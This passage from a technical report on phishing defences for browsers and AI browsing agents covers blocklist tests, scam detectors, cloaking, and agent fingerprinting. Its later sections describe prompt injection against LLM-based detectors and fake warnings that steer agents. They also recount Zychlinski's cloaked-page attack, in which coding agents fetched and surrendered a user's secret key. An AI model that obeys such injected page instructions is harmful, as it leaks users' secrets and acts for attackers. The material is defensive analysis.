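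Other tests have produced much higher figures. In *LayerX Finds that Perplexity’s Comet Browser is Up To 85% More Vulnerable* (Perlov and Warburg, 2025), Chrome blocked 47 of 100 recently reported phishing pages. In AV-Comparatives' *Anti-Phishing Certification Test 2026* (2026), some security products blocked at least 85% of 275 phishing addresses, the share required to pass.

| Test | Source of addresses | What the testers checked | Share caught |
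|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Reports to APWG | The downloadable Safe Browsing list | 18.4% |
| Perlov and Warburg | Public feeds such as OpenPhish and PhishTank | Chrome | 47% |
| AV-Comparatives | Spam emails and a web crawler | Security products, on pages still live | 85% or more to pass |

The source of the addresses probably explains much of the gap. Lee and colleagues write that Google is not a member of APWG and lacks access to its data, so their sample tests what Google finds independently. PhishTank, however, is open to anyone, including Google. The lists also overlap little. When Lee and colleagues compared their APWG addresses with seven other blocklists, OpenPhish contained under 6% of them and PhishTank contained none. A study's result can therefore depend heavily on which feed it uses.

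Studies also differ in what they count as a detection. Lee and colleagues downloaded the list using the older version 4 of the protocol, so they did not test Chrome's live check against the server, which can hold entries missing from the downloadable version. Their figure is therefore probably too low for current Chrome users. However, they also counted an address as detected even if Google listed it after the site had gone, when the listing no longer protected anyone. AV-Comparatives' *Anti-Phishing Test Methodology* avoids this problem by testing pages while they are still active. It also includes a sample of legitimate banking sites to show whether a product scores well by blocking too much.

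Studies also measure detection delay from different starting points. *Sunrise to Sunset*, an older study of attacks on one brand, measured from the first victim's visit and found that detection came nine hours later on average, in attacks that lasted about 21 hours from first victim to last. The delay is far longer when measured from domain registration, and *Registration Detection Deregistration* found a median of 16.3 days for maliciously registered domains.

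Estimates of how long a phishing page lasts differ widely. Google's figure is under ten minutes, compared with a median of 5.46 hours in Lee and colleagues' data and 94 hours in a Kaspersky study described in Dark Reading's *One-Third of Phishing Pages Active Less Than a Day* (2021). Selection bias could account for much of the difference, because researchers can follow a page only once someone has found it, and a page that lasts ten minutes may be gone before it reaches their feed.

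None of these studies measures the share of visits to deceptive pages that warnings prevent, although this figure matters most to users. The sites that Safe Browsing listed tended to live longer than those it missed. If the listed sites also attracted more visitors, Safe Browsing protects a larger share of potential victims than the share of addresses it lists. But if most victims arrive in a site's first hours, late listings protect fewer people than the coverage figures suggest.

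### The LayerX test of AI browsers

Perlov and Warburg ran their test in September 2025 to compare new AI browsers with established ones. The results were:

| Browser | Phishing pages blocked, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Edge | 54 |
| Google Chrome | 47 |
| Dia | 46 |
| Perplexity's Comet | 7 |
| Genspark | 7 |

Their employer, LayerX, which Akamai has since bought, sold a browser add-on that competes with the built-in protections, and reported a 98% success rate for it on the same task. This commercial interest is a reason to be careful with both the 98% and the headline's "85% more vulnerable". The 85% appears to be the fall in blocked pages, from 47 in Chrome to 7 in Comet. Comet let through 93 pages and Chrome 53, so Comet's users were about 75% more exposed than Chrome's.

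The gap between Comet and Chrome is still far too large to be chance, but Edge's lead over Chrome could be due to chance. Edge and Chrome agreed on about 80 of the 100 pages, while Edge alone was right on about 14 and Chrome alone on about 6. Two equally good browsers would produce a split at least that uneven more than one time in ten. Using both browsers' blocklists together would have stopped about 60 of the pages.

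Dia and Chrome gave the same result on 97% of pages, and LayerX concluded that Dia uses Safe Browsing in full. An AI browser can therefore match Chrome's protection if its maker integrates Safe Browsing fully. All three AI browsers are built on Chromium, but this doesn't guarantee working access to Google's threat data. Google offers that data for commercial products through a separate service called Web Risk.

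LayerX later reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas stopped only 5.8% of malicious pages. No independent laboratory appears to have confirmed the results for Comet, Genspark or Atlas. AV-Comparatives' *Anti-Phishing Comparative Test* (2025), run two months after the first LayerX test, included Chrome, Edge, Firefox and Opera but none of these three. The makers may have improved their products since LayerX tested them, so its figures are better evidence of how AI browsers performed at launch than of how they perform now.

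The LayerX figures also show only whether the browser blocked a page. An agent that reached one of the unblocked pages might have recognised the fraud and stopped. Wu and colleagues' experiments test that later stage, since each begins with the agent already on the site.

### Warning pages written for people

A browser's warning page is designed for a human reader. It fills the tab, explains the danger and usually offers a less prominent way to continue. What an agent receives depends on how its developers connected it to the browser. A screenshot would show the warning. A list of the page's text and controls might include the warning and the control that dismisses it, or might be empty because the warning belongs to the browser, not the website. An agent told to finish a purchase could treat the warning as another obstacle, like a cookie banner, and click past it.

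No published study appears to have tested how often agents do this with real Safe Browsing warnings. The nearest evidence concerns Comet, which the security company Guardio tested in *Scamlexity* because it was then the only publicly available AI browser that carried out tasks autonomously. Moonlock's *AI browsers are clueless about phishing and scams, study finds* quotes Guardio as saying that Comet's AI reached a page that Safe Browsing should have blocked, although Safe Browsing was active in the browser. This seems to conflict with LayerX's conclusion that Comet did not use Google's list. Safe Browsing may have checked pages that a person opened but not those the agent opened, or the entry for the page may not yet have reached the browser. Neither company's account establishes whether either explanation is correct.

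A safer design would have the browser refuse to load a listed address, report the refusal to the agent as a failed action and let only the user override it. This would extend the HTTP standard's advice on certificate errors to blocklist matches, which are stronger evidence of danger than many of those errors. Google's protocol allows this design, since it lists extra confirmation by the user as one acceptable response to an unsafe result.

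The refusal should also reach the agent through a channel that websites cannot write to. *Voluntary Servitude* (2026) found that fake safety warnings in page text could steer production browser agents towards an attacker's choice. An agent trained to obey anything that looks like a browser warning would be easier to manipulate in this way.

The timing of the check also matters more for agents. To save time, a browser can download a page while the blocklist check is still running. Educated Guesswork notes that this is acceptable for phishing because the danger comes from a person acting on the page, so the browser only has to finish the check before displaying it. Google went further in 2024 and announced a mechanism that would let a page load during its live check. A warning that appears a second late still reaches most people before they have typed a password. But a prompt injection can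 affect an agent as soon as the model reads the page, so the browser would have to withhold the page's text from the model until the check is complete.

### Pages fetched through a server

Some agents do not open pages in the user's browser. They send the address to a server run by the agent's developer, which downloads the page and passes its text to the model. Because the user's browser never visits the address, it does not check it against a blocklist, even if the browser is Chrome. Unless the developer has added a check to the server, the agent will read pages that are on the blocklist.

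Such a check is not difficult to add. Google's *No Storage Real Time Mode* describes a version of the live check that needs no stored list, which suits a server of this kind. Google also offers a simpler method in which the developer sends complete addresses, but this reveals them to Google. The server should check every address in a chain of redirects, such as the one that led to the fake ALDI shop.

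Two details of the service fit agents poorly. Google requires developers to show users a clear warning with specific wording, but during an automated task there may be nobody to see it. The mode without a stored list also treats a failed lookup as "safe". That default is reasonable for someone reading the news, but an agent about to enter a card number could be stricter and either retry the lookup or ask the user before paying.

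## Detecting deception from the page itself

A page that went online five minutes ago is probably not on any blocklist. To protect the page's first visitors, a browser has to judge it from its address, its contents and whatever else the browser can look up in time. Programs called detectors do this, usually by giving each page a score, and the browser warns the visitor if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more deceptive pages but also flags more honest ones.

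Some detectors look for statistical signs of phishing. Others check whether a page that displays a brand is on that brand's domain. The newest detectors use a language model to read the page or investigate the site behind it.

### Classifiers on address and page features

A classifier learns to tell phishing pages from honest ones from many labelled examples of both. In *PhreshPhish*, which presents a public collection of about 617,000 pages, Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025) describe the features that classifiers usually use. Some come from the address, such as its length and letter sequences. Others come from the page's HTML, including its links and scripts, or from records about the host, such as its location. Real-time classifiers often leave out host records because they take time to retrieve, and a check that delays the page should finish within a few hundred milliseconds.

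The simplest classifiers compute a weighted sum:

$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$$

Each $x_i$ is a feature, for example 1 if the host name contains "login" and 0 otherwise. Training sets the weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$ so that phishing pages tend to score higher than honest ones. Dalton and colleagues trained one of their models on 1.6 million features, most of them short sequences of characters or HTML tags.

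Phishing pages tend to have less code and shorter URL paths than legitimate ones. In the *PhreshPhish* data, the median phishing page had about 35,000 characters of HTML, compared with 250,000 for legitimate pages. At least half of the phishing URLs had no path beyond a single slash, while the median legitimate URL had a path of 29 characters. But the front page of a small legitimate shop may also have little code and a short path.

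Other classifiers use a language model to process the page's code. In *PhishLang*, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2024) discarded styling and kept the parts of a page where deception usually happens, such as headings, links, forms and buttons. They trained a model small enough to run inside a browser extension. Llama 2, a much larger model, was more accurate in their tests but took a median of 34 seconds per page. They also tried sixteen ways to alter a phishing page's code without changing its layout, and had to add six countermeasures to make their detector robust against these alterations.

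Bad training data can make a classifier look better than it is. When Dalton and colleagues cleaned an older public dataset, they removed 65% of its "phishing" pages, mostly because an error message such as "404 Not Found" had replaced the original page. A classifier could score well on such data by recognising error messages. Scores can also be misleadingly high when pages built from the same phishing kit appear in both the training and test data. Dalton and colleagues therefore tested on pages collected later than the training pages and removed close copies.

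### Comparing the brand with the domain

A reference-based detector looks for one particular contradiction: a page displays a company's brand but is not on that company's domain. It needs a list of brands with their logos and genuine domains. For the fake ALDI shop described earlier, it would work as follows:

1. It takes a screenshot of the page and locates the logo.
2. It compares the logo with those on its list and finds that ALDI's is the closest match.
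3. It looks up ALDI's genuine domains, which include aldi.com.au.
4. It compares them with the domain in the address bar and raises an alert because none matches.

*PhishParrot* (Nakano, Koide and Chiba, 2025) summarises two tools that detect deception from the page itself, Phishpedia and PhishIntention. Phishpedia recognises variants of a brand's logo in a screenshot. PhishIntention also checks whether the page tries to collect login details, partly by interacting with it. This check should avoid flagging news reports and resellers, which may show a bank's logo but do not ask for the bank's password. However, it could miss a fake shop that asks only for a card number.

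A reference-based detector needs no phishing examples for training, and a new page design does not help the fraudster as long as the brand remains recognisable. The detector also works on large hosting platforms, where the domain's reputation is little help in identifying phishing. A bank's login form on Blogspot, for example, is suspicious however reputable Blogspot is. Dalton and colleagues found that many phishing addresses belonged to legitimate services such as Vercel and Blogspot.

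The list of brands is the main weakness. Fraudsters imitate a few brands far more often than the rest, so a moderately long list can cover many attacks. But it leaves out small companies, as Chrome's list for lookalike names does. Companies also use several domains, and if one is missing from the list, the detector will flag the company's own site. Image matching is also slower than a simple classifier.

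### Language models that read and investigate

A language model can often recognise a brand from the text alone, because its training data included many companies and their domains. It can also assess claims unrelated to any brand, such as guaranteed investment returns. In the simplest set-up, the model receives the page's address and text and returns a score. Dalton and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro this way, without labelled examples.

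*ScamFerret* (Nakano, Koide and Chiba, 2025) lets the model investigate further by giving it nine tools, including ones that search the web, look up domain registrations and search certificate logs. At each step, the model sets out what to look for, chooses a tool, reads the result and decides whether it needs more information. After at most ten steps, it gives a verdict with reasons. For an unfamiliar shop, it might read the front page, follow the link to the company details, check when the domain was registered and search for customer complaints.

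The researchers tested the system on 1,200 scam sites and 1,200 legitimate ones. The English-language scams were fake shops and technical support, cryptocurrency and investment scams, and the researchers added fake shops in German and Japanese. For comparison, they gave the same model, GPT-4, a single prompt containing each site's address and top page.

| Test | Method | Scams detected | Legitimate sites flagged |
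|---|---|---|---|
| Four scam types in English | Single prompt | 79.0% | 12.5% |
| Four scam types in English | ScamFerret | 96.4% | 2.0% |
| Shops in three languages | Single prompt | 84.7% | 6.5% |
| Shops in three languages | ScamFerret | 98.8% | 0.3% |

The experiments date from April 2024, so the exact figures are mostly of historical interest, but the gap between the methods is informative. Some of that gap may come from reading more of the site and some from using outside sources. User reviews appeared in 64% of ScamFerret's explanations.

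The choice of sites probably helped ScamFerret. The scams came from public lists of reported sites, and many of the legitimate sites came from the review platform Trustpilot, so a web search had a good chance of finding useful information about either. It would find much less about a newly opened shop.

An investigation took 73 seconds on average and cost about $0.21 per site. Newer models may be faster and cheaper, but a browser could not make its user wait that long for every page.

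### Why most alerts can be wrong

Half of the sites in the ScamFerret test were scams. Deceptive pages are far rarer in ordinary browsing, so a much smaller share of alerts there is correct.

Suppose a detector catches 95% of deceptive pages and wrongly flags only 0.1% of honest ones. It checks one million pages, of which 100 are deceptive. It catches 95 of those, but it also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 honest pages, or about 1,000. Of its roughly 1,095 alerts, only 95 are right, which is 8.7%. Dalton and colleagues give the general formula:

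$$\text{precision} = \frac{R\,r}{R\,r + F(1-r)}$$

Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, $R$ is the detection rate, $F$ is the false-alarm rate and $r$ is the share of pages that are deceptive (the base rate). In the example, $R = 0.95$, $F = 0.001$ and $r = 0.0001$.

Catching all 100 deceptive pages would raise the share of alerts that are correct only to about 9%. Reducing false alarms helps far more, but the detector could flag only about one honest page in 10,500 if half of its alerts are to be correct, and only about one in a million if 99% are to be correct.

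Dalton and colleagues measured this effect by varying the share of phishing pages in their tests. They set each model's threshold so that it caught 90% of the phishing pages, with these results:

| Share of phishing pages | Precision: simple weighted sum | Precision: Gemini 2.5 Pro | Precision: text model trained on the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 90% | 94% | 97% |
| 5% | 60% | 79% | 86% |
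| 1% | 22% | 41% | 54% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 7% | 16% |
| 0.05% | 1% | 4% | 9% |

The best model appears to need little improvement in the first row, but about nine in ten of its alerts are wrong in the last row. A stricter threshold would improve precision but cause the model to miss more phishing. Published accuracy figures therefore mean little without the false-alarm rate and the share of deceptive pages in the test.

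Low precision makes it hard to block pages by default. With the detector in the worked example, someone who opens 100 pages a day would see a false warning about every ten days and a correct one about every fifteen weeks. They would soon learn to click through the warnings. The errors would also be concentrated on certain sites, since a detector that wrongly flags an honest shop's page will probably do so for every customer. Browser makers can reserve blocking for confirmed or near-certain cases, and use weaker scores to select pages for closer inspection or to trigger a milder warning.

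### Scam detection in Chrome

Chrome's language-model check runs only on pages that already look suspicious. Google released the first version with Chrome 137 in May 2025, as Bawa, Lim and Lu (2025) explain in *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome*. It targeted pages that falsely claim the visitor's computer has a serious problem and push them to pay for help or give a stranger remote access. The check had four steps:

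1. The page did something typical of these scams, such as using a browser function that captures the keyboard.
2. Chrome gave the page's contents to Gemini Nano, a small language model on the user's device, which extracted signals such as the page's purpose.
3. Chrome sent those signals to Safe Browsing, which combined them with other information about the site.
4. If Safe Browsing judged the page likely to be a scam, Chrome displayed a warning.

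Such a trigger can greatly improve precision. Suppose the detector in the worked example passes its 95 deceptive and 1,000 honest pages to a second check, which catches 95% of deceptive pages and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. About 90 deceptive and 10 honest pages would remain, so nine in ten warnings would be correct. This assumes that the two checks' errors are independent. In practice, the second check may well flag an honest page that the first has wrongly flagged.

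Running the model on the device let Google examine pages as the visitor saw them, including pages its scanners had never visited and pages that showed scanners different content. But the feature worked only on compatible devices, and TechRadar found its exact benefits over the earlier protection unclear.

In October 2026 Google moved the analysis to a larger Gemini model on its servers and extended it to cover fake antivirus and fake browser-update scams, according to Help Net Security's *Chrome flags malicious commands that scammers pass off as fixes* (2026). Chrome sends the page's text only if the site already shows strong signs of a scam, and Google promises not to log or keep the text. ETV Bharat's *Chrome Adds New Defences To Fight Online Scams* (2026) reports that the model returns the brand the page represents, the page's intent and a scam score. Safe Browsing then weighs these against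 the domain's reputation and other signals.

According to Infobae's *Cómo activar en Chrome la protección con Gemini contra estafas en internet* (2026), the check runs only in Enhanced protection mode. Users of the default mode still benefit indirectly when Google adds newly discovered sites to its blocklist.

Google also introduced a milder warning for "suspicious" sites, which it uses when it is less confident that a site is dangerous. This warning appears as a pop-up over the darkened page, and the visitor can mark the site as safe, according to Infobae's *Google lanza en Chrome alerta que distingue sitios “sospechosos”* (2026). Google still shows the full-page red warning when it is confident. The milder version lets Google warn about more pages without blocking them, but it could still drive customers away from an honest shop. In *Chrome adds suspicious-site warnings for 1 billion Enhanced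 Protection users*, Rijo (2026) raises the problem of legitimate pages being labelled suspicious.

Google says users of Enhanced protection are ten times safer than those in the default mode. That figure compares the average number of warnings shown in each mode, so false alarms raise it as much as correct warnings do. Google does not appear to have published detection or false-alarm rates for the Gemini check.

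In a "ClickFix" scam, a page describes a fake problem and asks the visitor to copy a command and run it on their computer. The copied command may differ from the one on the screen. Chrome now also sends suspicious copied commands, with personal information removed, to Safe Browsing, which can catch a malicious command that the visible page does not contain.

### Fraud without a contradiction

Brand imitation is relatively easy to detect because the page conflicts with a fact recorded elsewhere, but a shop that invents its own name and never delivers may not conflict with any recorded fact.

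Two new shops could have pages that are identical apart from their invented names. Both offer the same television at the same plausible price, but only one will send it. A detector that is given only the page has no sound basis for scoring them differently, however capable its model is, because the difference lies in what the sellers will do after payment.

Deceptive terms are sometimes easier to find. For the online course with the hidden membership, a model that opened the terms page could detect that the terms conflict with the advertised price.

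When a shop's pages are consistent, a detector has to rely on indirect signs, such as very low prices, a recent domain registration or missing company details. Honest new businesses share some of these signs. Of the 18 legitimate sites that ScamFerret wrongly flagged, 15 used phrases common to both scams and legitimate businesses, such as "free shipping", and 16 were cryptocurrency sites.

Customer reviews are better evidence of whether a shop delivers, but they appear only after people have bought something. In some of the cases ScamFerret missed, the model found no complaints and treated their absence as a sign of honesty. Treating the absence of reviews as a sign of fraud would penalise every new shop. Operators can also post fake reviews. Nakano and colleagues consider it impractical to manipulate all of ScamFerret's sources at once, but an operator may need to manipulate only one or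 two to create doubt.

### A detector that serves an agent

An agent can wait longer than a person to learn whether a page is deceptive. A minute-long check would be too slow to run on every page, but acceptable before an agent enters a card number at an unfamiliar shop. The agent could run a fast check on every page and the slow one only before logins, payments and downloads. At ScamFerret's 2024 price, the slow check would add about $0.21 to a purchase.

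False alarms do less harm if the agent can respond by asking its user or choosing another shop. An agent that reads 50 pages a day with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would needlessly interrupt its user about once every 20 days. A slower check with a 2% false-alarm rate, run on five new shops a month, would add one needless question about every ten months. An agent can therefore act on evidence that would be too weak to justify blocking a page for everyone.

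When an agent asks its user about a site, it should name the brand on the page, the brand's genuine domain and the domain it has reached. Asking only "Is this site safe?" leaves the user to judge the same page that may have misled the agent. If the user asked the agent to pay a bill at bank.example, ordinary software can also compare that domain with the current one without recognising a logo.

The detector should run as a separate step that the agent cannot skip. Even if the agent's model can recognise a scam when someone asks it directly, something has to prompt that judgement before the agent pays.

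A detector based on a language model is open to prompt injection because it reads text that the site's operator wrote. Bawa and colleagues listed this among the possible exploits that Google was studying, along with "timing bypass", which presumably means showing the deceptive content only after the check. Developers can limit the damage by preventing the model from taking actions and accepting only a few fixed fields from it, such as a brand and a score. Planted text could still produce a false score, so the final decision should also use evidence the page cannot alter, such as the domain's registration date.

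The agent also needs to know which checks a page has passed. Passing a check that looks only for brand imitation is almost no evidence that an unfamiliar shop will deliver. Before paying such a shop in advance, the agent would still need evidence from outside the page or a payment method that lets the user recover the money.

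## Sites that show different visitors different pages

A detector can check only the page it receives, and a cloaked site sends it a harmless page while showing human visitors the deceptive one. A site can also send the deceptive page only to agents, so that a person who opens the site sees nothing wrong.

### Why two visitors can get different replies

HTTP lets a server vary its reply based on anything in the request, and much of this variation is useful. For example, a bank's site shows each customer their own balance. Some sites send different code to phones and desktop computers based on the User-Agent header, which gives the browser's name and version. Search Engine Land's *Google Search launching Signed Exchanges for desktop users* calls this "dynamic serving" and notes that most sites do not use it.

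A server uses the HTTP header Vary to list the request headers that influenced its reply. Chrome for Developers' *Signed Exchanges launched for desktop sites* tells operators to mark pages personalised on the server with "Vary: Cookie". This header keeps a cache, which stores replies for reuse, from serving one customer's page to another. A cloaking site can leave the header out, and the browser will not detect the omission.

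TLS doesn't reveal whether a site shows different visitors different pages, because it checks each connection separately and nobody compares the replies. It also gives visitors no way to prove to others what a site sent them. The browser and the server protect the page's data with the same secret keys, so a visitor could have forged any encrypted record of it. No protocol requires sites to log their pages publicly, as browsers require for certificates.

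### How operators sort visitors

Cloaking checks fall into four classes, which operators often combine.

| What the site examines | What the operator hopes to learn | What a scanner needs to get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Whether the visitor is in the target country, and on a home, mobile or data-centre connection | Connections of several kinds in several countries |
| Declared browser | Whether the stated browser, device and language fit a likely victim | Different request headers, which are easy to change |
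| Script behaviour | Whether the visitor runs scripts, and whether the device looks ordinary | A full browser with a plausible configuration |
| Required interaction | Whether someone can click, solve a puzzle or complete a form | A person, or software that can operate the page |

Most phishing kits, the ready-made packages fraudsters use to build sites, include code for cloaking, which means showing different pages to different visitors. *PhishParrot* cites research that found this code in 2,831 of 2,933 kits (96.5%). Among 2,421 kits in the same research, about 82% checked the visitor's declared browser and 69% checked the network address. These figures describe what the kits contain, and an operator may not switch on every check. An older study of live phishing sites found that the share using cloaking rose from 23% to 34% between 2018 and 2019.

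A visitor who fails a check may see an error message or be redirected to the genuine company's site or Google's home page. Operators can easily recognise security scanners. A study cited in *PhishParrot* examined 23 scanners and found that they used too few network addresses and varied their browser configurations too little.

### How PhishParrot chooses a disguise

A scanner could try disguises at random, but this is slow. The *PhishParrot* experiments used 510 visitor profiles for comparison, made up of 17 combinations of operating system and browser, ten countries and three types of network. Suppose a site shows its phishing page only to people on home or mobile connections in Japan. That leaves $17 \times 1 \times 2 = 34$ suitable profiles, or one in 15. The chance that at least one of $n$ random visits reaches the phishing page is

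$$1-\left(\frac{14}{15}\right)^n$$

which is about 50% after ten visits and reaches 90% only after 34.

PhishParrot uses a language model to make a better guess, in four steps:

1. It visits the suspicious address once with an ordinary automated browser and records the domain's registration and certificate, the network traffic, and the page's text and structure.
2. It searches a database for earlier visits to similar sites. It picks five that reached phishing content and five that met with cloaking.
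3. The language model compares these cases and proposes request headers, a country and a type of network, along with the likely victims and its reasons.
4. PhishParrot visits the address again with that profile and passes the result to a phishing detector.

The method assumes that sites built with the same kit or run by the same criminal group use similar checks. It also needs labelled cases to start from, and Nakano and colleagues used 624 successful visits and 1,223 failures.

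Over 21 days in March 2025, the researchers ran the system on 32,487 suspicious addresses and gave the resulting pages to three detectors. They counted an address as phishing if at least five of the roughly 90 security engines on VirusTotal flagged it as malicious. The standard scanner in the comparison ran Chrome on Linux, without a visible window, from a data centre in the United States.

| Detector | Phishing caught with the standard scanner | With a random profile | With PhishParrot |
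|---|---|---|---|
| ChatPhishDetector (language model) | 61.9% | 68.0% | 95.0% |
| VisualPhishNet (screenshots) | 46.4% | 50.1% | 86.5% |
| StackModel (address and HTML) | 53.9% | 52.8% | 89.9% |

The second visit and the model's analysis added about 6.4 seconds per address, and the model cost $0.002. Random profiles were hardly better than the standard scanner, so it is not enough for a scanner to look like just any ordinary visitor. The system proposed 91 different profiles, more than half of which used Japanese connections. The third most common profile was Chrome on Windows in a US data centre, which is where many scanners run.

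Cloaking probably does not account for all of the improvement. PhishParrot also reduced the share of non-phishing addresses that ChatPhishDetector wrongly flagged, from 47.6% to 10.4%. Harmless sites have no phishing page to hide, so a better visitor profile should not make such a difference to those results. With the standard scanner, the detectors' overall accuracy was between 51% and 59%, not much better than chance, which suggests that something else was also wrong with that set-up. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of visitor profile matters, but weaker evidence of how large the effect is.

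### Cloaking aimed at agents

In October 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported a demonstration by the AI security company SPLX in which a website served one page to ordinary browsers and another to the crawlers that fetch pages for ChatGPT and Perplexity. The site told them apart by the User-Agent header. SPLX warned that operators could use the technique to influence product recommendations and hiring decisions.

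A scanner can expose a site that checks only the User-Agent header by sending an AI crawler's header and comparing the page it receives with the one a browser gets. The header is easy to forge. GreyNoise, a security company, found scanners that used the names of six AI crawlers from the same 824 network addresses in July and August 2026, according to PPC Land. A careful site operator would therefore look for the many other signs of an agent that are harder to fake.

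Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, ran six agents 30 times each on a site they had built, and compared them with 30 people and three traditional crawlers. They trained a classifier to name the visitor from four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Visitors identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Timing of requests | 85.7% |
| Set-up of the encrypted connection | 76.7% |
| Request headers | 82.0% |
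| Behaviour on the page | 100% |
| All four | 100% |

One obvious clue was that 89% of requests from the open-source agent Browser Use contained combinations of headers that no real browser would produce. Another was that the agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI never stated a preferred language. Those three were almost indistinguishable by their connections and headers, but could be identified by their mouse movements and typing. Another agent, Skyvern, filled in forms without pressing a key.

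Behaviour takes time to observe, however, and a cloaking site has to choose a page early. After three requests, the classifier scored just over 60% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and mistaken identifications. A deceptive site could gain time with a method that Kang and colleagues suggest for publishers, which is to show a non-sensitive page first and decide what to serve once the visitor has been identified.

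The perfect scores come from one site and a fixed set of tasks, and the team did not test agents that were trying to evade recognition. All the human participants used the team's laptop, so some of the "human" connection features may simply be features of that laptop, though this objection applies less to the behavioural features.

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared 56 students using their own computers with seven agents, including some that work inside a user's browser, such as Atlas and Claude for Chrome. Typing, scrolling and mouse movement again distinguished agents from people. Browser properties were much less useful when several agents shared the same ones, and a locally run agent also has the user's home network address. Cloudflare's commercial bot detection caught only one of the seven agents, so operators who rely on such a product would miss most of them, at least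 until their behaviour revealed them.

In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) distinguished six agents from people and from one another without watching their behaviour over time. They combined browser properties with details of the connection and the request headers, which may explain why they did better than *FP-Agent*, which used browser properties alone. They also found that tools meant to hide automation often made agents easier to recognise. An agent that cryptographically signs its requests would be even easier to identify.

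### The parallel-poisoned web

Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, combined agent recognition with cloaking. His internal test site showed people documentation for programmers, but it showed agents a demand to authenticate with a secret key stored on the user's computer, along with a command for retrieving the key. He tested the attack on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, using models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and it worked with all three.

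The experiment shows that an agent can give up a secret on a page its user would never see. How often this happens is unknown, because Zychlinski does not report how many times he ran each model. He also did not measure how reliably his server recognised agents, or test a browser agent on the public web. Zychlinski describes hidden instructions on a page that looks identical to the human version, but his experiment used a different page that openly asked for the secret. An agent that resists hidden instructions might still comply with an open request, since sites often ask for a key.

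Zychlinski suggests that agents vary their fingerprints to blend in with human visitors. The findings on stealth tools make this look doubtful, because a badly chosen disguise adds inconsistencies that a site can detect. He also proposes decoy agents that visit sites and raise an alarm if a page tries to extract data. Decoys don't need a disguise, because they are meant to be recognised as agents.

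### Why the evidence disappears

Suppose an agent buys the wrong item after reading a cloaked page. When the user opens the same address to find out why, the site shows the harmless version. Even if the site has stopped cloaking, the operator may have changed the page since. The only copy of what the agent saw may be in the agent's own records, if its developer keeps screenshots and page text. A bank or shop that disputes what happened can't independently confirm those records, because TLS doesn't provide proof of what the site sent that others can check.

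The same problem affects researchers. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for instructions aimed at AI systems. They point out that their survey would miss instructions that a site showed only to particular agents while sending Common Crawl a harmless page. When they reloaded pages from their collection in January 2026, 1,583 of the 4,608 instructions in the pages' HTML were gone. Operators may have removed them during routine updates, or the pages may have behaved differently in the researchers' automated browser. The team also checked pages by hand in a visible browser, but still calls this group ambiguous.

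Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how often live websites use cloaking to show agents harmful content. Comparing the page an agent receives with the page a person receives would not be enough to identify such sites, because honest sites also treat bots differently. Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth, for example, sends suspected bots to AI-generated decoy pages to waste their resources. Checking only home pages would also miss many differences. *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026) found that most differences between automated visitors' results appear after the home page. It also cites a study in which an automated crawl revisited the pages that 30 people had browsed and missed 45% of the websites where those people had encountered browser fingerprinting.

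### Fixing what a site delivers

Three mechanisms fix part of a site's content, so that someone can detect a change.

| Mechanism | Who vouches for what | What the browser can check | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subresource integrity | The page's author states the hash of a script or style sheet; nobody signs it | The file matches the hash | Long available in all major browsers |
| Signed exchanges | The site signs a request and its reply | The site's key signed this reply, whoever delivered it | Chrome, Edge and Opera, as of April 2024 |
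| Public logging of web application code | The site's developers commit to a version of the code in public | The code matches the logged version | Experimental |

Subresource integrity protects a page that loads files from another company's server. If shop.example uses a payment script from cdn.example, the shop's developer can put the script's expected hash in the page. The browser downloads the script, computes its hash and runs it only if the two match. This prevents a script altered by an intruder at cdn.example from running on the shop's page. It does not protect visitors from a dishonest shop, which can send each of them a different page containing a different script's address and correct hash.

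A signed exchange lets another server, such as Google's cache, deliver a page on a site's behalf. The site signs the reply with its private key. The browser verifies the signature, loads the page as if it came from the site's own origin, and displays the site's address. Chrome's developers announced in January 2019 that they intended to ship the feature (Ueno), but Can I use's *Signed HTTP Exchanges (SXG)* listed no support in Firefox or Safari in April 2024.

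A visitor who saves a signed exchange can show other people what the site signed, which an ordinary TLS connection doesn't allow. But the site can sign as many versions of a page as it likes, and a deceptive site has no reason to sign any. The format is also poorly suited to personalised pages. According to Cloudflare's *Signed exchanges caveats*, its service removes cookies and most other headers from the request because many browsers may receive the same signed page. web.dev's *Signed Exchanges (SXGs)* describes the format as a delivery mechanism that leaves the content unchanged.

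Public logging deals more directly with sites that send different code to different people. Its developers started from encrypted messaging sites, whose operators promise that even their own servers cannot read users' messages. But the server also supplies the program that encrypts the messages, so it could send one user a program that leaks them, and nobody else would notice. Rosenberg, Alkotob and colleagues (2026) compare this with phone apps, where an app store prevents unauthorised changes, gives everyone the same app and keeps a log of versions.

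Web Application Integrity, Consistency, and Transparency (WAICT) is a proposal that aims to provide these properties without a central store. Cloudflare's *Improving the trustworthiness of Javascript on the Web* describes it as an effort by browser makers, cloud companies and developers of encrypted messaging, with the backing of the web standards body W3C. Mozilla's *Trustworthy JavaScript for the Open Web* (2026) explains that once a site opts in, the browser rejects any code from the site that is missing from a public log. Researchers can inspect the logged code and know that users are running the same code.

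In May 2026, WAICT was an early prototype available through a setting in Firefox Nightly, the browser's test version. A related experimental extension, Freedom of the Press Foundation's *WEBCAT*, had 32 users in June.

Even full adoption would change little for a fake shop. Logged code can still fetch prices and text from a server that varies them for each visitor. If the operator instead fixed all the text in the logged code, the log would prove that every visitor saw the same false claims. The store that posed as ALDI did not need to treat customers differently, because its invented certifications could mislead all of them. A log would be more useful to investigators, who could recover a deceptive script after the site had gone offline, but only if the site's operator had opted in.

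### Comparing copies from several places

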